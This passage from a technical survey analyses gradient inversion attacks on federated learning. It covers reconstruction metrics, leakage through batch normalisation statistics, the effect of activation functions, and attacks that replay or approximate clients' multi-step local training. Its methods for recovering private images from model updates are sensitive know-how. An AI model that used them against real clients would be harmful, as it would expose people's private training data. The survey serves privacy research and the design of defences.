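None of the average LPIPS values is close to the limit of 0.1, and most of the average PSNR values are no better than a grey picture might score. Yet both studies show reconstructions with recognisable animals and objects. PSNR drops sharply when a picture is a few pixels out of place, which hardly matters to a person looking at it. The disagreement about whether 224-pixel images are safe is therefore partly about what counts as recovery. The target networks also differ, since Du and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 with random weights.

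Ye and colleagues also tested which gradients their attack needs. ResNet-34 has four blocks of convolutional layers, and using only the deepest one, which has about 60% of the parameters, gave an LPIPS of 0.36. Adding the next two blocks improved this to 0.27, but adding the block closest to the image and the rest of the gradient worsened it to 0.42. A correct image matches all of these gradients, but having to match the last ones made it harder to find.

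### Access to batch normalisation statistics

During training, a batch normalisation layer rescales its inputs with the mean and variance of the current batch. It also keeps running averages of both, which it uses after training to make predictions. For example, the layer turns an activation of 3 into 1 if the batch has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, but into 1.5 if it uses a running mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. An attacker who substitutes the running averages for the batch statistics therefore passes the wrong values to all later layers, and even the true image would not reproduce the observed gradient.

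*Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) found that the published code of Geiping and colleagues gives the attacker the exact statistics of the private batch. The main results for GradInversion also assume that the attacker has these statistics. Huang and colleagues repeated the attack with less information on 16 CIFAR-10 images and on a single ImageNet image.

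When the attacker normalised the dummy images with the final running averages, the reconstructions were poor. A better version of the attack normalised the dummy images with their own statistics and used the running averages only in a penalty term, as GradInversion does. It recovered the CIFAR-10 images with some details missing, but its reconstruction of the ImageNet image was unrecognisable. Huang and colleagues recommend using batch normalisation while keeping each batch's statistics private.

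Large images may still be at risk when clients follow that advice. GradInversion's code was not available, so Huang and colleagues added its batch normalisation penalty to the attack of Geiping and colleagues, but left out the group of aligned searches that GradInversion also uses. In Yin and colleagues' tests, the full GradInversion attack was somewhat less accurate when it used the model's stored statistics, but it still had a better LPIPS than the older attacks. Ye and colleagues show that their attack reveals a lot even without the batch normalisation prior.

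Clients may also send the statistics without meaning to, because the running averages are often part of the model state they return. *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (2022) criticises earlier attacks for assuming fixed statistics, which do not match the gradients of real training, and estimates each batch's statistics instead. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes how to compute them exactly. After one local step, the returned running mean is

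$$\mu^{(t)} = (1 - \rho)\,\mu^{(t-1)} + \rho\,\mu^{\text{batch}},$$

where $\rho$ is a fixed weight, often 0.1. The server knows $\mu^{(t-1)}$ because it sent that value to the client. If it sent 2.0 and got back 2.3, the batch mean was (2.3 − 0.9 × 2.0) / 0.1 = 5. Keeping the statistics private therefore means leaving the running averages out of the update too.

### Text, numbers and clock hands

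Du and colleagues ran two attacks on ImageNet pictures to test whether they could recover fine detail from large images. One searched over pixels using total variation and batch normalisation statistics, and the other searched through a generator trained on ImageNet. The attacks failed to recover the time on clock faces, and they recovered only the background of pictures with numbers or text.

Du and colleagues suggest that gradients mainly reflect the features of a category, and that generators learn what a class looks like rather than the details of one picture. The smoothness prior is another possible cause, because it penalises sharp dark strokes on a light background. Losing such strokes would barely change the scores. A clock hand 40 pixels long and 2 pixels wide covers 0.16% of a 224×224 image. A reconstruction that replaced the hand with the white of the dial but was otherwise perfect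 would score 28 dB, even though the time could no longer be read.

Du and colleagues present only a few pictures and no success rate, so these examples do not show how often fine detail survives. Some gradients do preserve it. When a network begins with a wide linear layer, SPEAR can recover 720-pixel images up to rounding errors, so any legible text in the original would remain legible.

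## Activation functions

Batch size and resolution determine how many values an attacker has to find. The activation function affects how much information about each value passes through a layer, and how the gradient changes when the attacker adjusts a dummy image. Five functions appear in most of the experiments. In the table, $z$ is the function's input and $a$ is its output.

| Activation | Output $a$ | First derivative | Second derivative |
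|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | $1/(1+e^{-z})$ | $a(1-a)$ | $a(1-a)(1-2a)$ |
| Tanh | $(e^{z}-e^{-z})/(e^{z}+e^{-z})$ | $1-a^2$ | $-2a(1-a^2)$ |
| ReLU | $z$ if positive, otherwise 0 | 1 or 0 | 0, except at $z=0$ |
| Leaky ReLU | $z$ if positive, otherwise $kz$ | 1 or $k$ | 0, except at $z=0$ |
| GELU | $z\,\Phi(z)$ | $\Phi(z)+z\,\varphi(z)$ | $(2-z^2)\,\varphi(z)$ |

The slope $k$ is a small fixed number such as 0.01. $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $z$, and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of the curve's area to the left of $z$. Sigmoid maps every number into the range from 0 to 1, and tanh into the range from −1 to 1. GELU is a smooth function similar to ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs.

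### Second derivatives and lost values

An activation function can hinder an attack in two ways. First, it can make the search for the input harder. Gradient matching has to compute how the gradient changes when a pixel changes, so it differentiates the activation twice, and ReLU's second derivative is zero almost everywhere.

That sounds fatal to the attack, but the second derivative is only part of the calculation. Take the one-weight model again and pass its prediction through an activation, so that the prediction is $\sigma(wx)$. The label is still 0 and the loss is still half the squared error. The gradient with respect to $w$ is $g = \sigma(z)\,\sigma'(z)\,x$, with $z = wx$, and its response to a change in the private value is

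$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x} = w\,\sigma'(z)^2\,x + w\,\sigma(z)\,\sigma''(z)\,x + \sigma(z)\,\sigma'(z).$$

Only the middle term contains the second derivative. If the activation is ReLU, $w = 1$ and $x$ is positive, the middle term is zero and the other two add up to $2x$, as in the model without an activation. An attacker who starts from 1 therefore reaches the private value of 2 by the same steps as before.

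If the attacker starts from −1 instead, the search never moves, because the neuron is inactive there and both the dummy gradient and its slope are zero. The search rarely gets stuck so completely in a wide network, because a random image activates many of the neurons. Even then, when a change to the dummy image switches a neuron on, that neuron's gradient entries can jump from zero to another value, and the slopes computed just before the switch don't reflect the jump.

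An activation can also hinder an attack by discarding information. A ReLU neuron outputs 0 whether its pre-activation is −0.3 or −5, and its weight gradient is 0 in both cases. But other neurons usually receive the same data. In a linear layer, one active neuron is enough to recover a single example, and in a convolutional layer several filters pass over the same pixels.

Smooth functions can also lose values in practice. For an input of 8, a sigmoid outputs 0.9997 and has a derivative of 0.0003, so very little of the error signal passes back through it.

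### Recoveries from ReLU networks

Wei and colleagues wrote that ReLU "naturally prevents the full reconstruction" of training data because its gradient is zero for negative inputs, which removes information the attack needs. They consider sigmoid and tanh vulnerable because these functions never give the same output for two different inputs and pass the gradient from layer to layer almost without loss. They consider leaky ReLU vulnerable too because it keeps a small slope for negative inputs.

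The experiment measured the success rate and number of iterations for sigmoid, tanh and leaky ReLU, but not for ReLU, so only the argument supports the claim about ReLU. "Almost without loss" also overstates how well sigmoid preserves the error signal. Its derivative never exceeds 0.25, so five sigmoid layers shrink the signal at least 1,024-fold, ignoring the effect of the weights.

Geiping and colleagues had already recovered images from ReLU networks. Their attack reached 20.1 dB on ResNet-18, which uses ReLU throughout. The surviving terms in the formula above explain why such a recovery is possible, and the choice of optimiser helps to explain why it worked where earlier attempts had failed. Wei and colleagues note that the attack uses only the sign of each pixel's slope. A pixel therefore keeps moving even where its slope is tiny, which can carry the dummy image across the points where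 neurons switch on or off.

L-BFGS, the older optimiser, estimates curvature from how the slopes changed over recent steps, and sudden jumps probably make those estimates unreliable. This fits the earlier measurements, in which L-BFGS did badly on ResNet-18 but very well on a small smooth network. It also fits Eltaras and colleagues' finding that the original attack by Zhu and colleagues performed much worse with ReLU than with sigmoid.

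A 20 dB image is not a full reconstruction, so these results don't rule out a weaker version of the claim. Du and colleagues provide stronger evidence against it. They attacked a small convolutional network with ReLU, two max-pooling layers (which keep only the largest value in each small region) and one dropout layer, then changed one component at a time. The unmodified network gave an LPIPS of 0.0044. Removing ReLU lowered this to 0.0011.

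Du and colleagues present this as evidence that ReLU makes a model more resistant to attack. The difference is in the direction they claim, but both values are far below 0.1, the threshold above which they call an image unrecognisable, so an attacker gets a nearly perfect image with or without ReLU. The comparison also does not help anyone choose between activation functions, since a network without any would usually be a poor classifier.

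Changing other parts of the same network had a larger effect. Removing the biases raised LPIPS to 0.033, and shrinking the filters from 3 × 3 to 1 × 1 raised it to 0.151. The filter change was the only one of nine changes that raised LPIPS above 0.1.

Wei and colleagues argue more broadly that any component that interrupts the gradient can hamper an attack. They give dropout as an example, because it produces a different gradient each time, and say that pooling cannot prevent attacks because it has no parameters. In the ablation, removing dropout changed LPIPS only from 0.0044 to 0.0043, while removing max pooling lowered it to 0.0000. Pooling therefore made the attacker's reconstruction slightly less accurate, but not nearly enough to protect the image.

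### An attack that works with sigmoid

*Generative Gradient Inversion via Over-Parameterized Networks in Federated Learning* introduced CI-Net, an attack that adjusts the weights of an untrained image generator until the gradients of the generated images match the observed ones. The generator receives one fixed random vector and enlarges it step by step into a batch of images. The attack needs no pretraining or smoothness term. On a batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images, it reached an average of 31.40 dB, compared with 11.05 dB for the closest competitor.

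The generator has to be large. When the attacked model had 0.33 million parameters, narrow generators with 8 or 16 channels did poorly, but one with 128 channels reached an SSIM close to 1. The generator's convolutional structure makes it produce natural-looking images more readily than noise, even though it has enough weights to fit both equally easily in principle. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues used four images of pure noise as the private data, the same generator failed to recover them.

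Guo and colleagues found that CI-Net worked against ResNet-18 with sigmoid but not with any other activation they tested (ReLU, tanh, leaky ReLU, GELU and a version of leaky ReLU with random slopes). They concluded that this kind of attack poses little threat because modern networks rarely use sigmoid, and they advise designers to avoid sigmoid.

Their explanation is that the inputs to the activation functions mostly lie between −2 and 2, where sigmoid is nearly linear and the other functions are not. Over this range, sigmoid rises from 0.12 to 0.88, and a straight line with a slope of 0.204 stays within 0.03 of it.

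Error signals depend on the activation function's derivative. Sigmoid's derivative falls by a factor of 2.4, from 0.25 at an input of 0 to 0.105 at ±2, whereas tanh's falls by a factor of 14 over the same range, ReLU's switches between 0 and 1, and GELU's changes sign. The explanation therefore fits the sigmoid result. CI-Net's failure with tanh, which is also smooth, is evidence against the alternative explanation that CI-Net only needs a smooth function.

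It also implies that the name of the function matters less than the scale of the numbers entering it, because sigmoid is a rescaled tanh:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\tanh\!\left(\frac{z}{2}\right).$$

In a sigmoid network made of linear layers with biases, replacing each sigmoid with tanh, halving the weights into and out of each neuron, and adjusting the biases leaves the outputs exactly the same. The gradients of the two networks contain the same information. If a sigmoid network is exposed because its activations are nearly linear, a tanh network should be just as exposed when the inputs to tanh lie between −1 and 1. Testing tanh in that range would check this explanation directly.

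Another experiment by Guo and colleagues suggests that generator attacks don't always depend on sigmoid. Their attack on LoRA fine-tuning also adjusted a generator's weights, but its target was a vision transformer, a type of network that normally uses GELU. It worked relatively well on small images, though it used additional priors that CI-Net doesn't. Avoiding sigmoid is easy and blocks CI-Net as tested, but it doesn't rule out generator attacks in general.

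### GELU and the number of activation layers

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) make the most direct comparison of ReLU and GELU in *How Does a Deep Learning Model Architecture Impact Its Privacy?* They turned ResNet-50 into ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network that borrows design features from transformers, through a sequence of 14 models. They attacked each model on CIFAR-10 with Geiping and colleagues' method for 3,000 iterations. Three consecutive models differ only in their activations.

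| Activations | Accuracy | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 84.6% | 15.43 | 0.492 | 0.075 |
| GELU in place of ReLU | 84.4% | 12.42 | 0.175 | 0.242 |
| GELU, only one activation layer per block | 84.8% | 29.93 | 0.956 | 0.005 |

The attack was less effective with GELU than with ReLU, the opposite of what one would expect from ReLU's missing second derivative. Zhang, Liu and colleagues propose that GELU's smoothness makes a model more robust, so it reveals less about individual examples. Another possibility is that ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, whereas GELU is curved near zero, so the attacker has to search through a more curved function. Neither explanation has been tested separately. The 3 dB difference is also about as large as the standard deviations across images, which were 3.0 and 2.6 dB.

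Removing activation layers had a much larger effect, raising PSNR by 17.5 dB, the largest increase in the sequence. Accuracy barely changed, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have no reason to suspect that the new model leaked nearly perfect images.

It also matters which activation is removed. A ResNet block has an activation after each of its first two convolutions and a third after the skip connection, which adds the block's input to its output. In a separate test, removing the third activation helped the attacker noticeably, and removing all three helped most. The skip connection bypasses the first two activations but not the third, so removing the third lets information pass from block to block without going through an activation. When Du and colleagues removed the skip connections instead, reconstructions from ResNets became much worse, and some failed.

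GELU did not protect the transformers in the same study either. Swin-T, a vision transformer that uses GELU, leaked CIFAR-10 images at an average of 36.2 dB, compared with 11.3 dB for ResNet-50 with ReLU. The networks differ in many other ways, so the gap does not isolate the effect of GELU, but it shows that the choice between GELU and ReLU does little on its own to determine how much a network leaks.

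### Working backwards through the layers

Some attacks avoid the search altogether and reconstruct the input of each layer in turn, from the end of the network back to the image. At each activation, the attacker has the error signal for the output $a$ and needs the one for $z$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\,\sigma'(z).$$

The attacker doesn't know the activation function's input $z$, but can often compute the derivative from the output alone. Chen and Liu (2025) point out in *Gradient Inversion Transcript* that this works for ReLU, leaky ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. An output of 0.8 means a derivative of 0.16 for sigmoid, 0.36 for tanh and 1 for ReLU. If a ReLU outputs 0, the attacker cannot determine $z$ but doesn't need it, because the derivative and the error signal are both 0.

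Eltaras and colleagues rely on this property to get the error signals for the equations they solve at each convolutional layer. On the CIFAR-100 and MNIST images they show, their attack had a mean squared error of 0.00000022 and took about 6 seconds per reconstruction on an ordinary processor, compared with 0.093 and 61 seconds for Zhu and colleagues' attack. Reconstruction quality remained good when they switched from sigmoid to ReLU.

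ReLU still gives this attacker less information than an invertible activation such as leaky ReLU. With an invertible activation, the attacker can compute the activation's input $z$ from every output, and each $z$ gives another equation for the layer's input. A ReLU output of zero gives no such equation, so the attacker depends more on the weight gradient, where each 5 × 5 filter contributes 25 equations per colour channel. One channel of a 32 × 32 image has 1,024 unknown values, so the layer would need at least 41 such filters for the weight gradient alone to determine them.

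The versions of Eltaras and colleagues' attack for larger images and for batches require fully invertible activations. With such activations, they recovered 64 × 64 images almost perfectly and 112 × 112 images with some loss. On CIFAR-100, they recovered all 8 images from a batch of 8, 15 from a batch of 16, 24 from a batch of 32 and 32 from a batch of 48. Replacing leaky ReLU with ReLU would give a client real protection against this particular attack.

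GELU falls and then rises as $z$ increases, so two values of $z$ can give the same negative output. For example, −0.25 and −1.5 both produce about −0.10, but the derivative is 0.30 at the first and −0.13 at the second. The attacker therefore cannot tell which error signal is right, or even its sign. Eltaras and colleagues acknowledge that their method is less effective with GELU and the similar function SiLU, and suggest both as defences. However, a positive GELU output comes from only one value of $z$, which the attacker can find numerically.

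Chen and Liu use the same backward calculation differently. Their attacker doesn't know the model's weights, but has compromised one client's connection and can inject data to obtain pairs of images and gradients. The attacker uses 10,000 of these pairs to train a network that follows the attacked model's layers in reverse. An exact version learned weights close to the real ones, but it needed a lot of computation and was numerically unstable for large models, so in most experiments they replaced the exact formulas with small trained networks.

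On CIFAR-10 and a ResNet, this method alone reached only 15.5 dB, and gradient matching from a random start reached 10.8 dB. When Chen and Liu used the first method's output as the starting image for gradient matching, they reached 31.3 dB. The gradient therefore contained enough information for a close reconstruction, but the search from random noise did not find it. A weak result against a ReLU network may be due more to a bad starting point than to information removed by the activation.

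No activation is the safest against all of these attacks. SPEAR needs the zeros that ReLU produces, and CI-Net, as tested, needs sigmoid. Leaky ReLU defeats both, but layer-by-layer inversion works best with invertible functions like it, and Bouros and Liavas recovered batches of 128 from gradients of networks that used it. GELU hinders all three attacks, but gradient matching still recovered nearly perfect images from transformers that use it.

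## Local training steps before an update is sent

Most of the attacks described so far use the gradient of a single step. In FedAvg, a client takes several steps and sends only the final weights, so the server has to infer the private data from the total change in weights.

### A sum of gradients at hidden weights

Let $w_0$ be the weights the server sends out and $w_\tau$ the client's weights after $\tau$ local steps. Each step subtracts the learning rate times the gradient of the current batch. After $T$ steps,

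$$\frac{w_0 - w_T}{\eta} = \sum_{\tau=0}^{T-1} \nabla_w L(w_\tau;\, b_\tau),$$

where $b_\tau$ is the batch used in the step that starts from $w_\tau$. The server knows $w_0$ and $w_T$ but none of the weights in between. As *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (2026) points out, an attack that computes its dummy gradient only at $w_0$ therefore has the wrong target, and the mismatch grows with the number of steps.

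In the one-weight model, the weight starts at 1 and a private value of 2 gives a gradient of $4w$. With a learning rate of 0.05, the first step has a gradient of 4 and lowers the weight to 0.8. The second has a gradient of 3.2 and lowers it to 0.64. The server computes (1 − 0.64) / 0.05 = 7.2, which is the sum of the two gradients. If an attacker divides this by two and treats the result, 3.6, as the gradient at the starting weight, they estimate the private value to be about 1.90. After eight steps, the same method gives 1.44.

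The error arises because the weight changes. With a learning rate of 0.0005, eight steps would barely change the weight, and the attacker would get 1.99. One can therefore infer little about privacy from the number of steps without knowing the learning rate.

The number of steps also depends on the batch size, since a client takes one step per batch in each pass over its data. A client with 50 images that makes ten passes takes 500 steps with a batch size of 1, 100 steps with a batch size of 5 and 10 steps with a batch size of 50. With a fixed amount of data, a larger batch mixes more examples in each gradient but leaves fewer intermediate weights hidden, so the two effects on privacy can offset each other.

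### What the first layer still gives away

Extra steps do not protect a single example that enters a linear layer directly. The weights and the error signal $\delta_\tau$ change between steps, but the input $x$ stays the same. The weight gradients add up to $(\sum_\tau \delta_\tau)\,x$ and the bias gradients to $\sum_\tau \delta_\tau$, so dividing the first sum by the second still gives exactly $x$ unless the error signals sum to zero.

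Suppose the error signal for the earlier input (2, −1) is 0.3 in the first step and 0.2 in the second. The summed weight gradient is (1, −0.5) and the summed bias gradient is 0.5, so dividing the first by the second again gives (2, −1). The learning rate cancels in the division, so the attacker does not need to know it.

If the steps use different examples, the division gives a blend of their inputs. Suppose the first step uses an input of 1 with an error signal of 0.5, and the second an input of 3 with a signal of 0.3. The weight gradients add up to 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 and the bias gradients to 0.8, so the server gets 1.4 / 0.8 = 1.75, which is 62.5% of the first input plus 37.5% of the second. A single batch with the same inputs and signals would have given the same result. Bouros and Liavas call a correctly scaled gradient an affine combination of the inputs, meaning that these shares add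 up to 1.

The first layer's total change is therefore still a product of error signals and inputs, with one column of summed signals per distinct example. If a client makes ten passes over 20 examples, the change has a rank of at most 20, regardless of the number of steps. Attacks that separate whole batches from a wide first layer could in principle still use this structure. SPEAR would have fewer zeros to use because, barring exact cancellation, an example's summed signal at a neuron is zero only if the neuron is inactive for that example in every step. In deeper layers, the inputs change as the earlier weights change, so repeated passes can add new combinations of signals and inputs.

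All of this assumes clients use plain gradient descent. The Adam optimiser rescales each parameter's change separately, and its first step moves every parameter with a nonzero gradient by almost the same amount. Dividing a weight change by a bias change then gives roughly 1 or −1, whatever the input was.

### Treating the update as one gradient

Du and colleagues derive a formula for the error that several steps cause in a reconstruction. They consider a fully connected network that sorts examples into two classes, labelled 1 and −1. Let $\mu$ be the network's output multiplied by the label, and let the loss be $\ell = \log(1 + e^{-\mu})$. Multiplying the last layer's gradient by its weights and adding up the products gives

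$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_L} \cdot W_L = \frac{-\mu}{1 + e^{\mu}} .$$

An attacker with a single exact gradient can solve this equation for $\mu$ and try to work back to the input. If the client takes $U$ steps on the same data, the left side contains $U - 1$ extra terms, and the attacker gets a wrong value $\mu^{\text{rec}}$ instead of the true $\mu^*$. Their Theorem 4.2 estimates the error as

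$$\mu^{\text{rec}} - \mu^* \approx \frac{(e^{\mu^*}+1)^2}{\mu^* e^{\mu^*} - e^{\mu^*} - 1}\, \sum_{u=1}^{U-1} \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_L^u} \cdot W_L^0 ,$$

and then carries this error back through the layers to the input. Du and colleagues conclude that the reconstruction error accumulates as clients take more steps.

The theorem describes an attacker who makes the avoidable mistake of treating the sum of several gradients as a single gradient. If $\mu^*$ is 0.5, one gradient gives −0.189 and a second step adds almost the same amount, so the attacker has to solve for a total of about −0.378. The theorem predicts an answer of about 1.23, but the equation has no solution because its right side never falls below about −0.278. Dividing the total by two would remove nearly all of the error. Attacks that use the cosine distance do not need this correction, since they ignore the gradient's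 length. Changes in the gradient's direction as the weights move are the real obstacle for an attacker, and the theorem does not isolate their effect.

The last part of the derivation also uses transposed weight matrices instead of the inverses it needs. With a single weight of 2 and an input of 3, the output is 6, but the formula would return an input of 12. The experiments provide better evidence. Du and colleagues had a client take one to eight steps on the same full batch of four CIFAR-10 images or eight CIFAR-100 images. The table gives the LPIPS of the reconstructions.

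| Images | Attacker searches over | 1 step | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Pixels | 0.0189 | 0.1231 | 0.1499 | 0.1921 | 0.2522 |
| CIFAR-10 | Inputs and weights of a generator | 0.0750 | 0.0952 | 0.1554 | 0.1607 | 0.1984 |
| CIFAR-100 | Pixels | 0.0049 | 0.0404 | 0.1165 | 0.1653 | 0.2268 |
| CIFAR-100 | Inputs and weights of a generator | 0.0288 | 0.0630 | 0.1205 | 0.1514 | 0.1852 |

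By the fourth step, every score is above 0.1, the study's limit for counting an image as disclosed. Du and colleagues write that the attacker can still reconstruct the data after two steps, but the score for the pixel search on CIFAR-10 was already above the limit by then. Each test used the same images throughout, so the loss of quality comes from the extra steps, not extra data.

A second test used a new mini-batch in each step, as clients normally do. With four CIFAR-10 images per batch, the pixel search had an LPIPS of 0.0172 after one step, 0.0641 after two, 0.1075 after four and 0.1445 after ten. The attacker also had to recover more images with each step, reaching 40 after ten. Elsewhere in the study, a single gradient of 50 CIFAR-10 images gave an LPIPS of 0.1167, so most of the rise would probably have occurred even if the client had used all 40 images in one step.

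Those scores are for an attacker who did not know the batch size. An attacker who knew it did hardly any better, with an LPIPS of 0.1426 instead of 0.1445 after ten steps. Du and colleagues add that clients often hold thousands of examples and would take many more than ten steps.

Wei and colleagues measured a later decline on LFW faces, with the small LeNet network and one image at a time.

| Local steps | Success rate | SSIM | MSE | Attack iterations |
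|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.998 | 0.00022 | 25 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.981 | 0.00068 | 42.5 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.898 | 0.0018 | 94.2 |
| 7 | 0.85 | 0.659 | 0.0038 | 95.6 |
| 9 | 0.39 | 0.471 | 0.0055 | 97.9 |

Extra local training steps roughly quadrupled the number of iterations that successful attacks needed, whereas larger batches had not slowed them down. After ten steps, the attack success rate was 7% on LFW, 29% on CIFAR-10 and 44% on CIFAR-100. On MNIST, it fell to zero after seven steps.

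These success rates may overstate the protection, because an attack counts as successful only if the gradients match. If the attacker computes the dummy gradient at the starting weights, even the correct image's gradient stops matching the update after enough local steps. An attack can then be counted as a failure even though it produced a recognisable face.

### Replaying the client's training

An attacker can remove the mismatch by simulating the client's local training. The attacker starts from $w_0$, trains on the dummy images for the same number of steps, and compares the resulting weights with those the client returned. The attacker then uses automatic differentiation to work out how to change each dummy pixel to bring the two sets of weights closer together.

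In the one-weight model, eight steps at a learning rate of 0.05 turn a weight of 1 into 0.168. Replaying the training with a guess $x$ gives $(1 - 0.05x^2)^8$, which equals 0.168 when $x$ is 2. The intermediate weights don't need to be known, since the right guess reproduces them all. But replaying can add false answers. A guess of 6 gives the same final weight, because the weight alternates in sign while shrinking at the same rate.

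Geiping and colleagues had already used this approach for short local training. In *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging*, Dimitrov, Balunović and colleagues (2022) extended it to clients that make several passes over their data, with many batches in each. The server does not know which images were in which batch, and the client reshuffles them before every pass. The attack picks one random division into batches and uses it throughout, because the researchers found that most divisions lead to similar weights by the end of a pass.

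The attack also uses a separate set of dummy images for each pass. For ten passes over 50 images, it therefore reconstructs 500 dummies, ten for each private image. These should agree, but the attacker does not know which dummies belong together. The attack solves this with a penalty that does not depend on order:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}} = \frac{1}{E^2} \sum_{e_1=1}^{E} \sum_{e_2=1}^{E} \left\| g(\hat{X}_{e_1}) - g(\hat{X}_{e_2}) \right\|_2 .$$

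Here $\hat{X}_e$ is the set of dummy images for pass $e$, and $g$ summarises a set regardless of the order of its images. On handwritten characters, $g$ was the average image. On CIFAR-100, it was the highest value at each pixel after random convolutions. After the search, the attack matches similar dummy images from different passes and averages them.

The tests used untrained convolutional networks and clients with 50 images each. FEMNIST contains 28 × 28 pixel handwritten digits and letters. An image counted as recovered if its PSNR exceeded 20 dB on FEMNIST or 19 dB on CIFAR-100. The attacker knew how many images belonged to each class. The table compares the full attack with one that treats the update as a single gradient.

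| Passes | Batch size | Steps | FEMNIST: replayed | One gradient | CIFAR-100: replayed | One gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 42.3% | 37.7% | 9.1% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | 63.1% | 13.7% | 55.2% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 63.8% | 11.8% | 62.7% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 5 | 100 | 65.5% | 8.3% | 58.8% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 1 | 500 | 49.5% | 5.2% | 12.2% | 1.3% |

Extra passes defeated the simpler attack but helped the one that replayed the training. On CIFAR-100, the share of images it recovered rose from 9.1% with one pass to 55.2% with five. Dimitrov, Balunović and colleagues suggest that images become easier to reconstruct because the client uses each one several times. A client that adds passes to protect privacy could therefore expose more data to a well-informed server.

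The replaying attack got worse at 500 steps but still recovered almost half of the FEMNIST images. Without the order-independent penalty, it recovered only 21.5%.

Labels also leaked even after many local steps. To infer them, the attack estimates certain averages of the network's activations and outputs at the first and last weights, then interpolates for the steps in between. After 100 steps, it got about 5 of a client's 50 labels wrong on both datasets. After 500, it got 14 wrong on FEMNIST and 8 on CIFAR-100. Using inferred labels, the complete attack still recovered more than 45% of FEMNIST images after ten passes of ten batches each, while the baseline recovered less than 10%.

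Replaying the local steps requires the number of examples, the batch size, the number of passes and the learning rate, which a server that sets the training configuration usually has. It also takes a lot of computation, because every correction to the dummy images requires differentiating through all the local steps.

### Replacing the replay with an approximation

Xu, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *AGIC*, avoid the replay by assuming that the weights hardly move. Their attack then treats all the local batches as one large batch and the total change as its gradient at the starting weights:

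$$w_T - w_0 \approx -\eta \sum_j \nabla_w L(w_0;\, b_j) .$$

The attacker needs to know the number of examples and the local learning rate, and the rate must be low. Xu and colleagues used a rate of 0.0001 and warn against the approximation at 0.01. Du and colleagues used 0.01 when training networks to study the effect of training stage.

At the low learning rate, local steps offered little protection. AGIC reconstructed four CIFAR-10 images at 17.18 dB from a single gradient, and at 16.18 dB when the client used the images in four separate steps. Geiping and colleagues' attack fell from 14.42 to 14.11 dB, although it replayed the four steps. With eight images in eight steps, AGIC took 6.7 minutes and Geiping and colleagues' attack took 33.2 minutes.

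AGIC's better scores come mainly from a separate change, which gives later convolutional layers more weight when comparing gradients. Without this weighting, AGIC reached 14.25 dB in the four-step test, about the same as the replaying attack. The approximation therefore saves time without losing accuracy under these conditions, but the comparison doesn't show that it extracts more information from the steps.

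Xu and colleagues also combine updates from different passes over the data. The attack first reconstructs each update's images roughly, finds the ones that look alike, and then searches for one image that fits both updates. On CIFAR-100, with four local steps and two images per batch, a second update raised the PSNR from 15.65 to 16.66 dB. This test assumed that the attacker had already matched the batches correctly. The result suggests that splitting training into more rounds can give the server several chances to reconstruct the same image.

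Zhu, Yao and Blaschko (2023), in *Surrogate Model Extension (SME)*, allow the weights to move further. Their attack compares the total change with a dummy gradient at a surrogate model, which lies on the straight line between the first and last weights:

$$\hat{w} = \alpha w_0 + (1 - \alpha)\, w_T , \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1 .$$

The attack adjusts $\alpha$ and the dummy images together until the gradient at $\hat{w}$ points in the direction of the total change in the weights. This adds only one unknown to the search, and each iteration computes a dummy gradient at only one set of weights, however many steps the client took.

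It is easiest to see why such a point can exist when the model has only two weights. Training then follows a curved path on a plane, and a straight line connects the path's two ends. The gradient points to one side of this line at the start of training and to the other side at the end. Because the gradient changes continuously, it must be parallel to the line somewhere along it.

This argument can fail in higher dimensions. Zhu, Yao and Blaschko construct a corkscrew-shaped path for which the cosine similarity along the line never exceeds about 0.71. However, they found that most of the gradient in real local training lies in a two-dimensional part of the weight space. Their theorem for larger models also assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks do not normally have, so the practical support for the method comes from this observation and the method's results. The method improved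 on the best earlier reconstructions and ran up to 100 times faster.

The one-weight model also shows why the surrogate needs a gradient with many entries. After two steps the average gradient was 3.6, and at a weight of 0.9 the private value of 2 has exactly this gradient. But the attacker does not know that 0.9 is the right weight, and at the last weight, 0.64, a value of 2.37 would fit equally well. A network's gradient has thousands or millions of entries, and a wrong pair of image and $\alpha$ would have to match all of them.

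*NL-SME* (2025) extends the idea to two model states to capture some of the variation along the path. It needs two dummy gradients per iteration and still does not replay the client's training.

*Deep Leakage with Generative Flow Matching Denoiser* (Baglin, Zhu and Hadfield, 2026) combines a surrogate model with a stronger prior. It uses a network trained by flow matching, which teaches the network to move a noisy image step by step towards a realistic one. The network predicts a small movement for a natural-looking image and a large one for an unrealistic image. The attack adds the size of this movement to its objective as a penalty, which favours images that need little correction.

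They attacked a small convolutional network after two epochs of federated training, with clients that trained on five local batches before reporting.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: PSNR (dB) | SSIM | Tiny-ImageNet: PSNR (dB) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed training | 12.71 | 0.171 | 12.03 | 0.142 |
| Surrogate model | 18.31 | 0.560 | 15.19 | 0.423 |
| Surrogate model and flow matching | 20.86 | 0.621 | 15.50 | 0.444 |

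Most of the improvement over replayed training came with the surrogate model. The flow-matching prior added 2.5 dB on CIFAR-10 but only 0.3 dB on Tiny-ImageNet. Baglin and colleagues trained the prior on ImageNet, and they stress that the attacker therefore does not need data like the client's. This is a fair description of the CIFAR-10 test but not of the Tiny-ImageNet test, because Tiny-ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet at lower resolution.

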